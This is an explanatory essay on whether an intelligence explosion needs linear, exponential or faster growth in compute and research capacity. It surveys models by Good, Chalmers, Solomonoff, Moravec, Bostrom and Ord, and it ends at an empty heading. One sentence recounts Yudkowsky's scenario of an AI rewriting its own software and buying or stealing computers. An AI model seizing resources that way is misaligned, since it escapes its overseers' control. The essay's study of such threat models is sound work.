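# Does an Intelligence Explosion Need Linear or Exponential Growth in Computing and Research Capacity?

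## What is growing, and what linear, exponential and faster growth mean

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Researchers call this loop, in which AI systems help to build better ones, recursive self-improvement. The loop could raise capability slowly or suddenly, depending on how its inputs (chiefly computing power and research effort) grow and how much improvement each additional unit of input brings.

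Small versions of the loop already exist. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes that AI has found better methods for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped to write the code of its successors. Ord also explains that the pace matters because a faster loop leaves less time for safety research and for society to respond, and widens the capability gap between a leading developer and a rival a few months behind.

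The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most later writers date to 1965. Good reasoned that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

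The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spells out the repetition that Good left implicit. If each machine can design one more intelligent than itself, and every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows. But Good's argument does not specify how long each machine takes to build or how much better it is than the last. Intelligence could even keep rising forever without passing a fixed limit, since gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, therefore saw "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue. The term means how much further a system improves by using the improvements it has already made.

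### The quantities that grow

"AI is growing exponentially" could refer to at least four things. One is computing power, or compute, which is the amount of calculation that the available chips can do. It has grown because chips have improved and companies have bought more of them. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending about 2.5-fold.

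Algorithmic efficiency rises when a program reaches the same performance with less calculation. The DeepMind group's cautious estimate is that this efficiency triples each year. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a better algorithm counts as if it were more chips. At the three rates above, effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten because each factor is uncertain.

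Research capacity is the amount and quality of human and AI work that can go into improving AI. While people do most of that work, research capacity grows at the pace of hiring and training. Once AI systems can do the work, more chips or more efficient programs let more of them work at once, so research capacity starts to depend on things that the research itself improves.

Finally, capability is what AI systems can do. It is the quantity that matters for an intelligence explosion, and the hardest to measure. Genewein and colleagues note that exponential growth in effective compute may produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or anything in between. Suppose effective compute rises tenfold each year. If every tenfold rise adds one point to a capability score, the score grows linearly. If capability is proportional to effective compute, it also rises tenfold each year. Data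 on chips and algorithms are not enough to determine which case is correct.

Some of the best-known mathematical models avoid the difficulty by leaving capability out. The economists' model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) tracks the efficiency of AI software. Ord objects that this describes an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", in which there are more and more copies of a researcher who gets no smarter. He still finds the model useful as a rough lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would when that brought greater returns.

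Growth in any quantity can be measured over calendar time or over rounds of design, where a round runs from when a system starts work on its successor to when the successor can take over. A growth rate per round can be converted to a rate per year only if we know how long the rounds last. Suppose each new system is 10 percent more capable than the last, which is exponential growth when counted in rounds. If every round takes a year, capability grows 10 percent a year. If every round takes a month, capability slightly more than triples each year. If the first round takes a year and every later round takes twice as long as the one before, ten rounds take 1,023 years and raise capability only 2.6-fold.

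### One equation, several shapes

Most mathematical treatments start from a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the quantity that grows and dA/dt is its rate of change at a given moment. The constant k sets the pace. The growth exponent p sets how strongly the present level of A feeds into its further growth. (Ord writes r for this exponent, a letter that other researchers use for a different quantity.) Starting from a level A₀, the equation has these solutions:

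| p | Level of A at time t | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A₀ + kt | Linear: the same amount in each period |
| 1/2 | (√A₀ + kt/2)² | Quadratic: faster than linear, slower than exponential |
| 1 | A₀e^(kt) | Exponential: the same percentage in each period |
| 2 | A₀ / (1 − kA₀t) | Hyperbolic: infinite at t = 1/(kA₀) |

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as A grows. If p equals 1, the rate is constant and every doubling takes the same time. If p is above 1, the rate rises as A grows, so each doubling is quicker than the last and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

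The word "accelerating" is ambiguous here. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) distinguishes absolute growth, the amount added per period, from relative growth, the percentage added. Exponential growth accelerates in the absolute sense, since the amount added increases each period, but its relative rate is constant.

These curves can look misleading. For example, three quantities might all start at 1. The first gains 1 each year, the second doubles each year, and the third follows 1/(1 − t/10), which is the case p = 2 with k = 0.1.

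| Year | Gains 1 a year | Doubles yearly | 1/(1 − t/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 512 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 10.9 | 955 | 100 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | infinite |

The hyperbolic quantity stays below even the linear one for nine years, and it overtakes the quantity that doubles yearly only in the last four days of year ten. At year nine, the most explosive of the three is level with the least explosive and about fifty times smaller than the exponential. The shape of a curve and its speed are different, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

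*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) therefore separates four questions: how much faster progress becomes when AI first takes over the research, whether it then accelerates, how fast it could get, and how far it can go before it meets physical limits. Even linear growth can bring an abrupt change. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes a "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence rises linearly while human intelligence stays constant. If the line is steep and the human range is narrow, machines seem unintelligent for a long time and then pass through the whole human range quickly, without any acceleration.

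### Two senses of "linear"

Growth is linear over time if it adds the same amount each year. A process is linear in a second sense if its output is proportional to its input, so that twice the research effort yields twice the improvement. The two senses coincide as long as the effort comes from outside the process. For example, a fixed staff of human researchers whose output is proportional to their effort makes the same amount of progress every year, so a graph of their total progress is a straight line.

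When a fixed share of output is fed back as input, a system whose output is proportional to its input grows exponentially. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give the example of a system in which 200 units of input produce 20 units of output. Two of those units become new input, so input grows by 1 percent. When input has doubled to 400, output is 40, four units become new input, and input again grows by 1 percent. Growth is exponential because this percentage stays constant. Proportional output is the case p = 1 in the equation above.

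The growth rate in the example depends on how much output the input yields. If 400 units of input yielded 50 units of output, five would go back in and the growth rate would rise to 1.25 percent. If they yielded 30, it would drop to 0.75 percent. Researchers who study AI software ask the same question when they estimate returns to research, meaning the number of times output doubles when the total effort so far doubles.

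So someone who expects "linear returns" from AI research and someone who expects "exponential progress" may be describing the same loop. Proportional returns are the dividing line between growth whose percentage rate falls and growth whose percentage rate rises. Sandberg observes that mathematical models of growth tend to produce at least exponential growth for this reason, and that even slightly increasing returns generally produce more radical growth.

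### Three things called an explosion

The mildest is a large but constant speed-up. If A(t) is the path that progress would take with human researchers alone, Ord writes a tenfold speed-up as A(10t), which packs a decade of progress into each year. The kind of growth does not change. A straight line becomes ten times as steep, and a quantity that used to double every year doubles about every five weeks. Ord calls this a "linear speed-up", even when the growth itself is exponential, and thinks that it would already bring many of the dangers. Automation could realistically lead to this outcome. Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, includes among the possible outcomes a higher growth rate that does not keep rising.

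Super-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would be about 1,300 times higher after one year and three trillion times higher after two, but it would still be finite on every date.

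Singular growth reaches infinity at a finite date. To tell whether growth is singular, Ord adds up the time each small gain takes. The hyperbolic quantity in the example takes 5 years to double, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, and these infinitely many periods add up to 10 years. A quantity that doubles every year never reaches infinity, because infinitely many doublings take infinitely many years. For a general growth law dA/dt = f(A), growth is singular if f stays positive and the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity is finite.

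Ord shows that super-exponential growth need not be singular, meaning that it need not reach infinity in finite time. The two coincide in the family dA/dt = kA^p, where every exponent above 1 gives singular growth. Under the slightly different law dA/dt = A log A, growth is doubly exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential, but A remains finite at all times. If the model also has AI systems improve in separate rounds, growth is singular only if the length of each round, called the generation time, shrinks towards zero.

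The mathematical border between the classes is exact but very hard to detect in data. Suppose k is 1 per year and A starts at 1. After ten years, exponents of 0.999, 1 and 1.001 give levels of about 21,000, 22,000 and 23,000. A becomes infinite only with the last exponent, a thousand years after the start. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singular explosion without strong assumptions about the form of the growth law. That seems right, and it is as much a reason to doubt confident forecasts of such an explosion as confident dismissals of one.

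Researchers use terms for fast growth loosely. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues call growth "explosive" when it is super-exponential. "Singularity" is even less precise. Sandberg counts nine meanings, and Chalmers uses the word for Good's repeated self-improvement whether or not any quantity goes to infinity.

Hardly anyone expects growth to become truly infinite. Ord is not sure that a single researcher in the field does, and Sandberg writes that few, if any, find infinite progress plausible. Researchers usually expect an S-shaped curve, which rises ever faster for a time, then slows and flattens as it nears some limit. A hyperbola may describe the early part of such a curve better than an exponential does, but something outside the model must intervene by the date when the hyperbola would reach infinity.

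Human population growth accelerated for many centuries and multiplied the population more than thirtyfold, but the acceleration was no guide to what came next. According to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, successive doublings from about 200 million people in the year 0 took 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model that extended the trend and gave an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

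Researchers disagree about how much growth an intelligence explosion needs. In a 1985 argument recounted by Chalmers, the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff held that the familiar exponential growth in computing speed becomes explosive once machines of human ability design the computers. Ord works out a mathematical model in which equal gains from each round of design are enough, provided the rounds get shorter quickly enough, though he does not expect this pattern to hold indefinitely. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that better software could drive an explosion even if the stock of chips did not grow. Thorstad argues that even exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion, and that the case for faster growth sustained over many orders of magnitude is weak.

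## The view that exponential hardware growth becomes explosive once machines design the hardware

The oldest quantitative case for an intelligence explosion starts from Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of computer hardware doubles about every two years. People designed the hardware behind those doublings. If AI systems running on that hardware took over the design work, each doubling would speed them up, and the next doubling would come sooner.

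Yudkowsky gave the simplest version in a 1996 web essay, which Chalmers quotes. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' working time. Two years after AI researchers match human ones, their speed doubles. They can now do two years of work in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes a year. The one after that takes six months, the next three months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

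Growth stays exponential when measured in the researchers' own working time, with one doubling every two years. It becomes singular only in calendar time, because the researchers fit more working time into each calendar year as they speed up. If they could move to better chips continuously instead of waiting for each full doubling, their speed V would follow dV/dt = kV², which is the hyperbolic case (p = 2), and would reach infinity after about 2.9 years.

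The tenth doubling in the series takes 34 hours. In that time the researchers would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips, so any minimum time for a round of design would end the series well before it reached infinity.

The argument drew criticism at once. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected that computer power is not the same as smartness and asked for a more detailed argument about the doublings. Two years later, in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) conceded that the scenario was not plausible as a forecast, because nothing justified assuming that the doubling time would hold forever or that AI researchers would have exactly human abilities. Yudkowsky had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and considered it pessimistic because it left out gains in intelligence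 and new technologies such as quantum computing. By 2013 Yudkowsky's explosion scenario no longer relied on the hardware trend. In that version, an AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals existing computers, so it does not have to wait for new chip factories.

### Solomonoff's model

Solomonoff (1985) gave an older and more careful version of this view in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He tracked the size c of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and the computing power x that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, when the community is still entirely human.

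dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, a constant yearly budget R buys more artificial researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff assumed that the human community was halving the cost of computing every four years, and he set A so that a community of constant size would do the same. A community twice as large would halve the cost every two years.

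Together the equations give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, and because of the squared term, c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive budget. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community (R = 1), Solomonoff's date is 4.62 years away. With a tenth of that budget it is 11.11 years away, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. The budget never grows in this model, so the explosion comes entirely from falling prices, which the artificial researchers help to lower.

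Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would therefore have cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinity about 11 years later, in the mid-2030s. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold in those 11 years.

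The dates cover hardware only. Solomonoff thought that machines of human ability would probably also need a general theory of problem solving, which he expected to take one to 50 years. In an afterthought, he said that his price for a brain's worth of hardware might be three to ten times too low. On the other hand, he might have overestimated how large a machine would have to be to match the whole community, because the parts of one large machine could share everything they know, while human scientists rely on talking and writing.

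### Faster researchers and smarter ones

Chalmers calls the process in Yudkowsky's series a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion. Either could happen without the other. Designers could become a thousand times faster while thinking no better, or each generation could be smarter than the last but take just as long to build. Chalmers also notes that Solomonoff discusses a "population explosion", in which the number of artificial researchers grows. Of the three terms, this one best describes Solomonoff's equations, in which cheaper computing increases the number of researchers.

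Gains in speed and intelligence can reinforce each other. Chalmers imagines a machine that needs two years of its own working time to build a successor twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. If every successor can do the same, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within four calendar years. The laws of physics rule out infinite growth, but Chalmers thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, which would leave room for very large finite gains.

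The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that speed alone would matter much, objecting that running a machine faster only saves time. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, argues that the time saved would itself make such machines powerful. Scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. The reply concedes that they might still have to wait for equipment, such as a new particle accelerator. A speed explosion would therefore raise capability most in work that is mainly thinking, whereas chip-making also needs factories.

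### How strongly knowledge must raise speed

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) worked out how much the conclusion depends on the link between knowledge and computing speed. He writes W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, in units that eliminate the constants. A fixed number of people working without computers add knowledge at a steady rate, so dW/dt = 1 and W = t. Moravec first assumes that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, because independent innovations compound. For example, an algorithm that halves the calculation needed and a chip design that doubles the calculation done make a computer four times as effective. This gives V = exp(W) = exp(t), so speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, even though knowledge grows linearly.

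If computers do the research, knowledge W grows in proportion to their speed V, so dW/dt = V. The outcome depends on how V is related to W. In the table, speed starts at 1 in every case.

| Link between speed and knowledge | Growth of knowledge | Speed at time t | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = W | dW/dt = W | e^t | Exponential |
| V = W² | dW/dt = W² | 1/(1 − t)² | Infinite at t = 1 |
| V = exp(W) | dW/dt = exp(W) | 1/(1 − t) | Infinite at t = 1 |

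In the last case dV/dt = V × dW/dt = V², which is the continuous form of Yudkowsky's series.

Moravec came to think V = exp(W) much too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete and searching through a growing stock of it may take more and more computation. But weakening the link between V and W does not remove the singularity. With V = exp(√W) it moves from t = 1 to t = 2, and with V = exp(W^(1/4)) it moves to t = 24. It also remains with V = W², which would hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec calculated how much later the singularity comes as the exponent approaches 1. If W starts at 1, it comes at t = 10 for V = W^1.1 and at t = 100 for V = W^1.01.

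If speed is proportional to knowledge, handing the research to computers produces exponential growth but no explosion. But a proportional link does not fit the history that Moravec assumed. If V = W and a constant number of people add knowledge steadily, speed grows linearly, not exponentially as in Moore's law. Steady human work produces exponential growth in speed only if speed depends exponentially on knowledge, and in that case an explosion follows once computers take over the research. A proportional link fits Moore's law only if research effort itself grew exponentially.

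The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to a book on the singularity, starts from the proportional link and still gets faster-than-exponential growth. He adds a third quantity, N, for the resources that society devotes to computing, and knowledge (W) then grows in proportion to N × V. If N grows exponentially, so does the percentage growth rate of knowledge, and W follows a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially. If knowledge initially grows at 10 percent a year and resources double every five years, the growth rate will be 20 percent after five years, 40 percent after ten and 80 percent after fifteen, but knowledge remains finite on every date.

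Kurzweil thought the historical record supported this pattern. He estimated that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. He rejected a true singularity because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

Sandberg points out a weakness in Kurzweil's model, which assumes without argument that resources (N) grow at a fixed exponential rate, regardless of how much knowledge there is. Better technology presumably makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on computing. If knowledge increased N at all in this way, the double exponential would become a finite-time singularity.

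### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in more general terms in *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that people and machines apply to the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement requires.

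If the system supplies all the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance is a constant k, then dI/dt = I/k and intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom calls constant recalcitrance "a rather special case" and then considers a case in which it falls. In that case, outsiders apply a constant effort c before the system can contribute to its own design, and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of Moore's law and software advances combined. Constant effort produces steady doubling only if each unit of improvement gets easier in proportion to the system's intelligence, so recalcitrance must equal 1/I.

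Bostrom then assumes that this pattern continues to the crossover, the point at which the system contributes as much effort as everyone outside it. After that, dI/dt = (c + I) × I. Bostrom reports that the next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, that capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and that it becomes infinite at 18 months. Solving the equation confirms these figures, up to rounding. The last figure is exactly 18 because, under this equation, the time from the crossover to infinite capacity always equals one doubling time at the old pace.

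Before Bostrom, Moravec also considered people and computers working side by side, with dW/dt = 1 + V and V = exp(W). These give dV/dt = (1 + V) × V, which is Bostrom's equation with c = 1.

Bostrom offered both scenarios "for illustration only" and expected physical limits to intervene before growth became infinite. He made the weaker claim that strong feedback after the crossover tends to make the transition faster than it would otherwise be. He thought a transition taking decades was less likely than a quicker one but could not be ruled out, partly because the first human-level system might already need supercomputers too expensive to scale up.

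### Whether Moore's law ran on constant effort

Solomonoff, Moravec and Bostrom all base their models on the assumption that a roughly constant human effort repeatedly doubled computing power. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, since chip makers needed an eighteenfold increase in research effort to keep Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014. Each doubling took more work than the one before, so Bostrom cannot infer from this history that recalcitrance fell as 1/I.

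Thorstad is right about the history, but the correction weakens the argument less than one might expect. At one doubling every two years, the 43-year period contains 21.5 doublings. If the eighteenfold rise in effort was spread evenly over them, each doubling took about 14 percent more work than the last. In Yudkowsky's series, the second doubling would then take 1.14 years instead of 1, the third 0.65 instead of 0.5, and the whole series 4.7 instead of 4. The series would stop converging only if each doubling took at least twice as much work as the one before. At that rate, effort would have had to rise about three-million-fold over the same period.

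Thorstad goes further and concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware gains increased, and that Bostrom's model would then not give even exponential growth. This confuses the effort needed per doubling, which rose eighteenfold, with recalcitrance, which is the effort needed per unit of improvement. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the last, so recalcitrance measured in units of computing power fell more than 100,000-fold over the period, only somewhat more slowly than 1/I.

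Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his other objection, that intelligence rises much more slowly than hardware capacity. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's equation, in which the design effort comes from the system's intelligence. It is less of a problem for Solomonoff's version, in which better hardware adds researchers, or for Yudkowsky's series, in which it speeds them up. Those versions depend on how much extra research the extra computing power yields. If each doubling is 14 percent harder than the last, the series still converges as long as every doubling of computing power raises research output by more than 14 percent.

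The eighteenfold figure may also understate how fast the real effort grew, because engineers were designing chips on ever better computers. If those computers did much of the work, each doubling took more effort than the figure suggests. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asks how much progress would slow if Intel's chip engineers had to use computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018. He did not work at Intel and could only guess, but he doubted that the old machines would slow progress to its 1998 pace or that the new ones would make it ten times faster. If he is right, human engineers supplied most of the effort, and the historical record is a fair guide to what they could do with limited help from machines.

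The past trend is a poorer guide to whether the doublings will continue. Solomonoff noted that the cost of computing had kept falling only because engineers moved to radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He could see enough candidate technologies to reduce the cost by several more factors of ten. He wrote that expecting further reductions rested only on "a faith based on performance of the past". Bostrom acknowledged that Moore's law might have ended by the time a machine reached human-level intelligence.

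## The view that steady gains are enough if each round of design is quicker

In the hardware argument, each round of design doubles the designers' speed. Chalmers's version of Good's argument requires only that each system build a successor better than itself by some fixed minimum amount, so equal steps are enough to reach any level eventually. The time this takes depends on the length of the rounds, and Ord has worked out how quickly the rounds must shorten for equal steps to become an explosion.

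### An induction from equal steps

Chalmers argues that the first machine more intelligent than any human would lead to superintelligence, which he defines as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Suppose the first machine exceeds its creator's intelligence by δ. If every system can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, repeated rounds will eventually reach any given level of intelligence. The argument works even if every gain is exactly δ, so that intelligence grows linearly with the number of rounds.

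The argument needs a minimum step, δ. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of improvements approaches a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the one before. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), a response to McDermott and other commentators, Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series because no step may be smaller than δ. This is logically correct, but the argument then depends entirely on the claim that each system can achieve an improvement of at least δ.

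Chalmers supports that claim with his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He states it in two forms. In his 2012 reply, designers who are δ more intelligent can design systems that are δ more intelligent, so each step is equal. In the formal version of his 2010 argument, the gains are ratios. If people can build a machine 10 percent more capable than themselves, that machine can build one at least 10 percent more capable than the best that people can build, and therefore at least 21 percent more capable than people. Capability then grows exponentially over successive rounds. Thorstad counts Chalmers among those who model an intelligence explosion as exponential growth, which fits only the 2010 version.

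The difference between the two forms is small at first but becomes enormous later. All four patterns in the table start with a gain of 10 percent. The last column shows how many rounds each pattern takes to reach a hundredfold increase, which Chalmers suggests as a possible mark of superintelligence.

| Gain in each round | Level after 10 rounds | Level after 100 rounds | Rounds to reach 100 times the start |
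|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the current level | 2.6 | 13,800 | 49 |
| 10% of the original level | 2 | 11 | 990 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, ... of the current level | 1.33 | 1.67 | About 60 billion billion |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, ... of the current level | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never |

The equal steps in the second row are already a mild case of diminishing returns, because the hundredth step adds less than 1 percent to the level reached by then. In the third row, the percentage gain is divided by the round number. Capability still rises without limit, but too slowly for this to matter in practice. The last row is Chalmers's own example of how the proportionality thesis could fail. The gains halve each round, and capability never exceeds about 1.21 times its starting level.

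### Whether better designers build proportionately better systems

Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he still finds proportionality plausible. He expects a 10 percent increase in the relevant abilities to produce breakthroughs that improve the next generation by much more than 10 percent. As evidence, he compares the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their design ability seems relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

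Thorstad has two replies. The first is that the example concerns a single moment, and a favourable one, since early computer designers had all the easy discoveries ahead of them. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall over a long series of improvements.

The other reply is that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so the example does not show that more intelligence brings proportionately more design capacity. Chalmers could speak only of design capacity instead, because his formal argument works for any ability that increases the power to build systems with more of the same ability, such as skill at programming. But Thorstad points out that the Turing example then fails, because Turing's computers may have had no design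 capacity at all, and the gap in design capacity between Turing and an average person was not obviously small.

Both replies succeed against the example but weaken the thesis less, partly because Chalmers does not need it to hold forever. He notes that it could be restricted to one type of system and to a limited number of rounds, such as 100. At 10 percent a round, 49 rounds would be enough. Equal steps require even less, since the percentage gain can keep falling. Even so, one observation from the 1930s and 1940s is very little evidence about 49 consecutive rounds of AI design, let alone 990.

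A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks offered a parody that illustrates the same difficulty. A "superteacher" would be better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including the teaching of teachers, so it could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and that the limits of the human brain may make returns diminish. Defenders of the original argument who say that AI design is free of those limits need evidence about AI design, because the induction has the same form in both cases. Chalmers wrote that he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since his argument's success might largely depend on it.

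### How long a hundredfold increase takes

The induction does not establish how soon superintelligence would arrive. To conclude that it would come "soon after" the first machine to surpass humans, Chalmers adds the premise that such machines will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. Each later step would then take much less time than the step from humans to the first machine. He cautiously defines "soon after" as within decades, but thinks that within years would not be unreasonable.

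Fast hardware makes every round shorter, but it does not by itself make each round shorter than the last. If the machines think a thousand times faster than people and that advantage stays the same, rounds of equal difficulty take equal time, and equal steps produce a straight line. The line may be very steep, of course. How steep depends on the length of a round and on whether the gains compound:

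| Length of every round | Time to 100 times the start if gains compound (49 rounds of 10%) | Time to 100 times the start with equal steps (990 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 49 years | 990 years |
| Three months | 12 years | 248 years |
| One week | 11 months | 19 years |
| One day | 7 weeks | 2.7 years |

When each round of design takes three months, a hundredfold increase takes 12 years if gains compound and 250 years if they come in equal steps. Equal steps would produce the same increase within three years if each round took only a day.

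Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because existing trends would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Average scores on intelligence tests have risen by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and culture also develops. Chalmers answered that three points a decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years. He thought this might take people somewhat beyond the present human range, but not by anything like the gap between a human and a mouse. The timing matters because steady gains in intelligence already exist and are too slow to amount to an explosion.

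### When equal steps become singular growth

If the rounds keep getting shorter, equal steps no longer give a straight line. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord proves an exact condition for when the result is singular growth. Let Tₙ be the generation time of round n and ΔAₙ the amount that the round adds to capability. Growth is singular if and only if both of the following hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... add up to a finite number.
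- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + ... add up to infinity.

Ord calls the first condition, that the generation times have a finite sum, the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. The second, the boundlessness condition, is that the gains add up to infinity. If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on that date. If the generation times do have a finite sum, infinitely many rounds are finished by some date, and if their gains add up to infinity, capability has passed every finite level by then.

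Equal gains always meet the second condition, since adding the same amount without end gives an infinite total. The outcome then depends on how the rounds shorten. In each row of the next table, the first round takes two years.

| Length of successive rounds, in years | Time for 10 rounds | Time for 100 rounds | Time for 1,000 rounds | Growth if gains are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Infinite at year 4 |
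| 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8, ... | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | Infinite at year 3.3 |
| 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, ... | 5.9 | 10.4 | 15.0 | Exponential |
| 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, then always 1/4 | 5.3 | 27.8 | 252.8 | A straight line from the fourth round |

The first row has the same timetable as the hardware argument's series of doublings, but each round adds a fixed amount of capability. In the third row, round n takes 2/n years, so the rounds shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit. Each tenfold increase in the number of rounds takes about 4.6 more years, so capability grows exponentially, by about 65 percent a year once the early rounds are over.

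In the third row, which is a natural case, each step takes the same amount of work and designers work at a speed proportional to their capability. A system that has taken ten times as many steps then finishes the next one in a tenth of the time. This is the p = 1 case of the basic growth equation, in which equal steps produce exponential growth. To get singular growth from equal steps, speed must rise more than proportionally with capability. In the second row, it rises with the square of capability (p = 2). In the first row, it doubles with every step, which is the exponential link between knowledge and speed that Moravec later judged much too optimistic.

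Steady gains are therefore enough, but only if the designers keep getting faster, and that requirement can soon become physically absurd. If each round takes half as long as the last, the hundredth takes about 10⁻²² seconds, in which light travels much less than the width of an atom. If each round adds 10 percent of the original level, capability has by then risen only 11-fold. The second row is less extreme, with a hundredth round of about an hour and three quarters.

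Ord stresses that neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In one of his examples, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2 to the power A. If capability starts at 1, it rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, only 2.1 years in, it is a 620-digit number. Growth is still not singular, because the round times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., have no finite sum. In the other example, the rounds shorten very slightly faster, with round n taking 1/n^1.01 years and adding only 1/n to capability. Growth is now singular, and capability becomes infinite after just over 100 years, though it only triples in the first 2.1.

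Knowing whether growth is singular therefore helps little in judging how dangerous it would be over any period that people might plan for. The theorem is more useful for understanding the models in the hardware argument, which treat feedback as continuous, so that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. When feedback has to pass through separate rounds, even extremely fast growth stays finite unless the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero. For example, if every round takes a year and each system's capability is the square of the last, starting from 2, capability passes 4 billion in five years. The doubling time keeps falling, but because each round still takes a year, capability never becomes infinite. Ord concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity is rare in continuous models but normal when improvement comes in rounds.

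### How short a round could get

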